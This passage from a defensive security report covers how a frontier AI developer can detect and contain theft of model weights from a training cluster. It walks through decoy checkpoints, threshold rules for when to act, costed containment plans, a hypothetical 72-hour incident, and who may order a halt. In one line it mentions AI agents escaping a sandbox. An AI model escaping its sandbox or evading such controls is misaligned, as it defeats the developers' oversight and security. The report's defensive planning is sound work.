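A training cluster would be hard to imitate convincingly, because an intruder with administrator rights expects to find thousands of busy GPUs, a job that logs its progress and checkpoints that change on schedule. It is easier to imitate a single machine, such as an engineer's workstation or a server that leads to storage. The sandbox must have no route to the real weights, and the team cannot assume it will hold, since OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July 2026. An intruder who already knows the real cluster is also likely to become suspicious if moved to an imitation.

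**A decoy checkpoint** is a false or worthless copy placed where a thief would look. CISA describes the general method, in which defenders plant invented data ("honeytokens") and fake accounts that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. RAND's study includes decoy systems among its SL3 measures. But no developer has published an account of using a decoy checkpoint against a thief, and no published test measures how well one works.

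A decoy is most clearly useful as an alarm. In the earlier example, only 8% of an ordinary alarm's alerts were real. Suppose a decoy catches half of all thefts, but someone opens it innocently on only 1 day in 10,000. In 100,000 days with 100 thefts, it would produce 50 real alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 83% would be real. To keep innocent reads that rare, the developer has to exclude the decoy from backups, virus scans and routine file searches.

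Decoys can also waste the thief's time. If one real checkpoint sits among nine decoys of the same size and the thief cannot tell them apart, they will copy 5.5 files on average to get the real one. A transfer that would take 23 days at 1 Mbit/s would then take about four months. But the thief may find the real checkpoint much sooner by reading the training job's settings to see which file it last saved, or by loading a small part of each file and testing it. An insider may already know which file is real.

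To fool an intruder who tests it, a decoy would have to contain working weights, such as those of an old model the developer has already released. A file of random numbers of the right size would fool only an intruder who doesn't inspect it. The team could add the kind of watermark that Brown and colleagues tested, which might later identify the stolen file. The team should never use a recent or unusually capable model as the decoy, because it could leak.

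If the thief is already copying the weights, the team could in theory send useless data for the rest of the file. A thief who has half of the real weights would keep copying and end up with a model that doesn't work. But the storage system would have to treat the thief's reads differently from the training job's, and a mistake could corrupt the run. The thief could also detect the switch by comparing the file's hash with a recorded one. Cutting off the reads is simpler and safer unless the developer has built and tested the switch beforehand.

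### Optimal-stopping models of when to act

Deciding when to end a watch resembles an optimal stopping problem, in which someone observes a process over time and has to choose the best moment to act. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) applies this idea to network defence.

Hammar and Stadler model a defender who cannot see directly whether an intrusion is under way. At each time step, the defender sees only signs such as security alerts and login attempts, uses them to update the probability of an intrusion, and chooses either to continue or to act. Acting disrupts the service, and waiting during a real intrusion lets the damage grow. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy is to act once the probability passes a threshold. If the defender has several measures to take in turn, each has its own threshold, and the last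 measure requires the highest probability.

A simplified example shows how the probability of a theft changes with new evidence. Suppose the team puts it at 8% after the first alert, and an unexplained checkpoint read occurs in 30% of the hours when a theft is under way and in 3% of the hours when none is.

| What the team sees next | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8% |
| One unexplained read | 47% |
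| A second read in the following hour | 90% |
| Instead, three quiet hours after the first read | 25% |

The threshold depends on the costs. In the simplest version, which looks only one hour ahead, the team should act when the probability exceeds:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + extra loss from waiting if the theft is real)

A 4-hour halt over a false alarm costs the example cluster $1.2 million. If a fast route for copying the weights out is open, and waiting another hour during a real theft would cost an expected $60 million, the team should halt once the probability of theft reaches 2%, which means acting on the first alert. If an egress cap reduces that expected loss to $0.8 million, the threshold rises to 60%, so the team can wait through the first unexplained read and act on the second.

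The full model looks further ahead and takes account of what the defender may learn later. Its threshold is only as good as its assumptions, several of which fit a theft of weights poorly:

| Assumption | Difficulty for a theft of weights |
|---|---|
| The defender knows how often alerts occur with and without an intrusion | No public data exists on thefts from training clusters |
| The attacker follows a fixed pattern | A spy may go quiet, which lowers the estimated probability |
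| There is one intrusion at a time | OPM had two |
| The defender can put a number on each cost | The value of stolen weights is very uncertain |
| The defender's actions stop the intrusion | An incomplete eviction does not |

Hammar and Stadler estimated the alert frequencies by running attacks on an emulated company network. A developer could do the same on a test cluster, but the estimates would reflect only the attacks its staff thought of. Hammar and Stadler later modelled an attacker who adapts to the defender, which partly addresses the second difficulty.

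WithSecure's responders tried to build a calculator that teams could use to decide whether the time was right to act. They gave up, partly because nobody in the industry had been recording the necessary figures.

The threshold rule is also meant for a defender who waits because they are unsure whether an intrusion exists. A watching team usually knows it has an intruder and waits, as OPM did, to learn how far the intrusion goes. Under the rule, a team that is certain of an intrusion should act immediately, because the model assigns no value to learning about backdoors and stolen accounts.

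A team can adapt the idea by estimating how much each further day of watching would improve the eviction. Suppose it thinks an eviction today has a 60% chance of removing all access, and that waiting one more day would raise this to 75%. If a thief who keeps some access would later get the weights half the time, the extra day reduces the risk of later theft by 7.5 percentage points. If the weights have a 3% chance of getting out during that day despite the cap, watching is worthwhile. If a second day would raise the chance of a complete eviction only to 80%, it would reduce the later risk by 2.5 points but carry the same 3% risk, so the team should evict the intruder after the first day.

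## Choosing the measures, their order and their end

A response team usually takes more than one measure. It may cap outgoing traffic in the first hour, cut the connections in the third, halt the job later that day, and lift each measure at a different time. In the worked example below, cutting the connections removes most of the risk with almost no downside. It is harder to judge whether a halt adds enough protection to be worthwhile.

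### When to act

WithSecure describes three approaches to the timing of a response.

| Approach | When it fits | Example in a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A small incident that the team catches early | Someone has used one engineer's stolen password on a machine with no route to the checkpoints |
| Best-effort | Waiting could cause severe harm, even though the team does not yet know the full scope | A server is sending a checkpoint to an unknown address |
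| Timed | The intruder is not about to do harm, and the team needs time to prepare or finish investigating | A spy has been idle for months and has never touched checkpoint storage |

Immediate action is for everyday incidents. WithSecure counts an incident as major if, for example, it affects a critical system, will take more than five hours to resolve or needs coordination with other departments. A suspected theft of weights is major from the start, so the team usually has to choose between best-effort and timed action.

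WithSecure's responders weigh four things, in order of importance: how well they can see the network, how much of the compromise they have found, how far the intruder has got, and what the intruder wants. Visibility is first because the team needs it to judge the other three.

On the first call, the team decides whether the intruder has reached their goal or is close to it. When the target is model weights, an unexplained checkpoint read or an unexplained copy inside the network is enough to conclude that they have or are. If so, the team should immediately take whatever containment measures it can and accept that the intruder may keep some access. If not, the team improves its monitoring and investigates the full scope of the intrusion, repeating these decisions every few hours. Once it knows the full scope, it removes the intruder as soon as it can.

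WithSecure generally considers an "estimated" scope good enough to act on, meaning that the team knows the intruder's main methods and finds no new ones on the machines it discovers. An experienced team should reach this point within 72 hours. A team that acts in the first 12 hours usually has to take broader measures because it knows less. It may have to reset every password in the company, whereas a better-informed team could reset a dozen.

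A frontier developer should not assume that an intruder wants money, because states are the leading suspects. WithSecure recommends that assumption, until they learn otherwise, only for organisations that have limited ability to investigate and do not run critical infrastructure. The motive hardly matters while someone is copying the weights, since the team has to block outbound transfers either way, but it matters more afterwards. WithSecure expects politically motivated intruders to keep attacking until they succeed, so a developer that has evicted a spy should prepare for another attempt.

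Based on its experience with ordinary company networks, WithSecure believes this procedure can guide a team through 90% of major incidents. Nobody has tested the procedure on a theft from a training run.

### What to compare

WithSecure's procedure covers when to act but does not help a team choose between measures, for example between cutting the network and halting the run. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012, gave six criteria for that choice. In 2025, NIST replaced the guide with recommendations by Nelson and colleagues, which mostly list factors for judging how serious an incident is.

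| 2012 criterion for choosing a measure | Closest point in the 2025 edition | What it means for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Possible damage and theft | Importance of the asset; effect on data | How late in the run the exposed checkpoint is |
| Need to preserve evidence | Balance between quick recovery and investigation | Whether the team needs the contents of the machines' memory |
| Availability of services | Effect on the organisation's functions | Whether training can continue |
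| Time and resources needed | Available resources | Whether the firewall rules already exist |
| Effectiveness, partial or full | No direct equivalent | A cap slows a transfer, and a complete cut stops it |
| Duration of the solution | Duration of the measure | A halt costs more every day |

The 2025 edition adds the stage of the attack, the type of attacker and the chance of recovery. These help a team decide how urgent an incident is, but the 2012 list is more useful for comparing two measures. Nelson and colleagues explain that such details now change too often for a single fixed document. *Containment*, part of Amazon Web Services' guide to security incidents, still refers customers to the 2012 criteria.

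The two editions also differ on watching an intruder. In 2012 NIST wrote that monitoring outside a sandbox "should not be used", because an organisation that knowingly leaves a compromised system running may be liable if the intruder uses it to attack others. Nelson and colleagues keep the warning about delay but drop the ban.

The 2012 guide also warns that some malicious programs regularly contact another machine and, if the contact fails, encrypt or overwrite the disk. A team should therefore make its stored checkpoints read-only before it cuts the network.

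CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* can help a developer work out the rest of the order. Its database lists the intended outcome, required preparation and risks of more than 100 countermeasures. The developer could write similar entries for its own cluster. For example, the entry for revoking access to checkpoint storage would list creating a new write-only account for the training job as preparation.

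### A worked comparison of four plans

A team can compare its plans by adding the expected loss from theft to the cost of halting:

expected total = chance that the theft succeeds × loss if it does + days halted × cost per day

Every number in this example is an assumption that the reader can change. The loss from a successful theft is $1 billion, and a halt costs $6 million a day, as in the earlier example. The run is in pretraining and can continue without outside connections, so cutting them costs nothing.

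| Plan | Assumed chance of theft | Expected loss | Cost of halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Watch only | 20% | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| B. Cut egress, keep training | 3% | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| C. Cut egress, halt for two days | 2% | $20 million | $12 million | $32 million |
| D. Isolate the site, halt for five days | 1% | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |

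The percentages already account for the possibility of a false alarm. For example, the 20% could be a 40% chance that the theft is real multiplied by a 50% chance that it succeeds if nobody intervenes.

Cutting egress and continuing to train is the cheapest plan if the loss is $1 billion. The two-day halt is cheapest for losses between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion, and the five-day halt is cheapest above that.

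#### What the halt adds

Compared with watching, cutting the network reduces the expected loss by $170 million and costs nothing. Adding a two-day halt brings the reduction to $180 million, but the halt costs $12 million, more than the extra $10 million it saves.

A team can apply the same test each day. If halting costs $6 million a day and a theft would cost $1 billion, another day of halting has to reduce the chance of theft by at least 0.6 percentage points. The two-day halt reduces it by an average of 0.5 points a day, so it narrowly fails. The team can start with a four-hour precautionary halt and extend it for as long as it passes this test, without committing to five days in advance.

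#### How the answer changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Totals are in millions of dollars.

| Changed assumption | Watch only | Cut only | Two-day halt | Five-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | **30** | 32 | 40 |
| The theft is half as likely to be real | 100 | **15** | 22 | 35 |
| The theft is twice as likely to be real | 400 | 60 | 52 | **50** |
| Idle GPUs do other work worth half their cost | 200 | 30 | 26 | **25** |
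| Each day of delay also loses $5 million in profit | 200 | **30** | 42 | 65 |
| The loss is $5 billion | 1,000 | 150 | 112 | **80** |

Watching is the worst plan in every row, so the case for cutting egress doesn't depend on precise estimates. The choice between the other three plans does, because a difference of one percentage point in the risk decides whether the two-day halt is worthwhile. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% risk from a 2% risk during an incident. When the totals are this close, the team should spend its time learning more about the intruder rather than refining the percentages.

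The loss is just as uncertain, and it depends on whose loss the developer counts. Stolen weights may harm people outside the company, for example if a thief uses them for cyberattacks. A developer that considers only its own $1 billion loss would keep training, but if the loss to everyone is $5 billion, the five-day halt is the better choice.

The comparison also leaves out tampering. If an undetected backdoor would cost $500 million and the two-day halt lowers the chance of one by a percentage point, the halt saves another $5 million in expected losses, enough to make it cheaper than the cut alone.

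#### When the cut stops the training

When RL training uses outside tools, cutting egress may be enough to stop useful training. The developer then pays for idle GPUs even if no one orders a halt.

If the connections stay closed for two days, cutting egress without a formal halt costs $42 million, of which $30 million is expected loss and $12 million is idle time. The two-day halt still costs $32 million, so it becomes the better plan. If the connections must stay closed for five days under every plan, the totals are $60 million for the cut alone, $50 million with a two-day halt and $40 million for full isolation. Full isolation, the strictest plan, is then the cheapest because it gives the most protection for the same idle time.

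The team could leave a few approved connections open so that RL training can continue. If this raises the chance of theft to 5%, the expected loss is $50 million, which is more than the $32 million cost of the two-day halt. Leaving the connections open would be cheaper only if the loss from theft were below $400 million. A developer that can switch the run to tasks that don't need outside tools avoids most of this problem.

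### The first 72 hours of a hypothetical case

In this invented case, a developer is on day 70 of a 90-day pretraining run with the 4 TB example model on 100,000 GPUs. The first alert comes early on a Saturday, and times are given in hours after that alert.

| Hour | What the team learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A routine check finds a 250 GB file on an evaluation server, and no scheduled job created it | The responder on call does not answer, so after 15 minutes the alert goes to the response manager |
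| 0:30 | The server has sent 90 GB to an unfamiliar address at 10 Mbit/s | The manager caps the main gateway at 10 Mbit/s, makes stored checkpoints read-only and stops their deletion |
| 1 | The file may be a compressed copy of the model, or an engineer's test version | The team meets on separate laptops, chooses to cut egress and keep training, and prepares the steps |
| 2:30 | About 101 GB has left | Within 20 minutes, the team denies all egress at the gateway, revokes the server's credentials and ends open sessions |
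| 3 | Test connections from the cluster fail | The team concludes that the transfer has stopped, and half of it goes home |
| 7 | The internet provider's records show the site sending 5 Mbit/s more than the gateway does | Staff unplug the management network's separate line; about 110 GB has now left |
| 8 | The intruder can reach the server controllers and may have altered the model | The incident leader orders a halt, and the team saves a checkpoint to new storage and isolates the site |
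| 12 | The scope is still unclear | An executive extends the halt, and the team resets every password and key it can |
| 12 to 24 | Copied memory contains the compression program, and a second copy of the file turns up on a backup server | The team preserves both copies as evidence where the intruder can't reach them |
| 24 | Investigators are still finding backdoors | The executive extends the halt by a day |
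| 24 to 48 | Newly examined machines show no new methods | The team searches for a second intruder, plans the eviction and consults lawyers about disclosure |
| 60 | Every step has an owner and a time estimate | The team removes the known backdoors and replaces the remaining credentials |
| 72 | Nobody has yet checked the model for tampering | The site stays isolated while the team repeats a day of training on rebuilt machines |

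At hour 3, the team tests the gateway and wrongly assumes that it is the only way out. The intruder has already switched to the management network. An engineer discovers the mistake four hours later by comparing two independent measurements of the same traffic. The team could have noticed it sooner, because the evaluation server was still reading the 250 GB file after the cut.

The developer is lucky that the management line is slow. At 1 Gbit/s, the missing 149 GB would have left in 20 minutes.

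Stopping the job at hour 2:30 would have added about $1.4 million in idle time without slowing the transfer, because the compressed copy was already on another server. The halt makes sense at hour 8 because the team now knows that the theft is real and that the intruder may have access to the training machines. If the team raises its estimates to 8% for the cut alone, 4% with a two-day halt and 2% with isolation and a five-day halt, the totals become $80 million, $52 million and $50 million. The totals for the two halts are nearly equal, so the team can start a halt and review it daily. By hour 72 the halt has cost $16 million.

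### Who may order a halt

An on-call engineer may hesitate to stop a run that costs $6 million a day. NIST observed in 2012 that decisions such as shutting down or disconnecting a system are much easier if the organisation has already settled its strategy. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the incident policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may keep decisions on the most disruptive measures for themselves.

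Leaders who keep that decision also have to be reachable. The 2012 guide suggests waiting perhaps 15 minutes for an answer before calling someone more senior. A thief with a 1 Gbit/s connection can send the 250 GB copy in 33 minutes, and two unanswered calls would use up 30 of them.

The more a measure costs, the more senior the person who authorizes it should be. The on-call responder could cap or cut egress alone, since both are easy to reverse. The incident leader could halt the job for up to four hours, which costs about $1 million. A longer halt would need approval from a named executive or a deputy, but if neither answers, the halt should continue. The policy should also protect anyone who orders a halt in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false, or people will wait until they are certain before acting.

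The executive responsible for the model's release should not make these decisions alone, because anyone judged on revenue or release dates has a reason to keep the run going. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting software or outside providers carry out some containment automatically. Automatic action suits an egress cap better than a halt, because an unnecessary cap does little harm. The contract for a rented cluster should state what the provider may do without asking, including whether it may shut down machines.

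Much of what frontier developers have published about stopping work concerns dangerous capabilities rather than intrusions. In its March 2025 comparison of safety policies, METR found that developers commonly promise to stop deploying a model if its capabilities outpace their safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process works for decisions that can take days, but a live theft requires someone who can act within minutes.

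OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has separate sections on responding to critical safety incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's response teams assess an incident's cause, scope and effects and take containment actions. OpenAI later introduced a rule for severe alerts about its own models' behaviour, which requires responders to pause the activity behind an alert unless they can disprove the alert within 30 minutes. This rule is closer to what a theft requires because it gives responders a default action and a deadline.

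Anthropic (2026) recommends that regulators treat weight theft as serious in itself, by defining a "critical safety incident" to include both unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights and malicious changes to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on governance, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that version 3 dropped the arrangements for keeping Anthropic physically able to pause, and worries that it may therefore not even consider pausing. Anthropic has since paused some RL environments and delayed a pretraining run, which shows that it can make planned stops. It doesn't show that Anthropic could halt a live run on a Saturday night, and a developer can only be sure of that ability by rehearsing.

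### When to reconnect the cluster

The Australian Signals Directorate's manual gives five tests for whether an intruder has gone, which can also help a developer decide when to reconnect a cluster. The last column applies the tests to the hypothetical case at hour 72.

| Test | Evidence a training cluster needs | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the entry route and the full extent | Logs explain how the intruder reached the checkpoints and every machine involved | Not met: nobody knows how the intruder first got in |
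| It has removed backdoors and unauthorised routes | Someone has listed and tested every outside line, including the management network's | Partly met: the tests are not finished |
| It has rebuilt or verified the affected systems | Clean servers and controllers, and a checkpoint the team can trust | Not met: the team is still checking the model |
| It has dealt with accounts, keys and links of trust | New storage and signing keys, including those that contractors and cloud providers use | Mostly met: one contractor has not replaced its keys |
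| A further search finds no sign of the intruder | Clean results from logs kept outside the cluster, and no unexplained traffic | Not met: the search has not started |

The manual does not set a number of days or a pass mark. The first test may be impossible to meet if the intruder broke in long ago and the logs are gone. WithSecure accepts that responders sometimes never find the original cause. The team can then compensate by rebuilding more machines and keeping tighter limits on outgoing traffic. Nelson and colleagues add that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose methods are not fully known.

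Once the team has a trusted checkpoint and clean machines, it can often restart a pretraining job while the site is still isolated. It can then open approved connections one at a time, measuring the site's total traffic after each. Remote access for staff and links to other sites should come later, because an intruder can do more with them. RL training that uses outside tools has to wait until the connections it needs are open again.

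The team also needs a limit on unexplained traffic. In the hypothetical case, the thief still lacks 140 GB of the compressed copy, and 20 days of training remain. Sending the rest in that time would require an average of 0.65 Mbit/s. If the team can account for all but 0.3 Mbit/s of the site's traffic, the thief cannot complete the copy over the network before the run ends. The finished model will need its own protection after that.

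Each emergency measure should have an end date, so that nobody works around it or forgets to remove it. NIST's examples in 2012 were a four-hour workaround, a two-week workaround and a permanent solution. The egress cap should probably be permanent. The ban on remote administration could last two weeks and be extended if the tests are still unmet. If unexplained traffic rises above the agreed limit after the cluster reconnects, the on-call responder should cut the connections again without waiting for a meeting.
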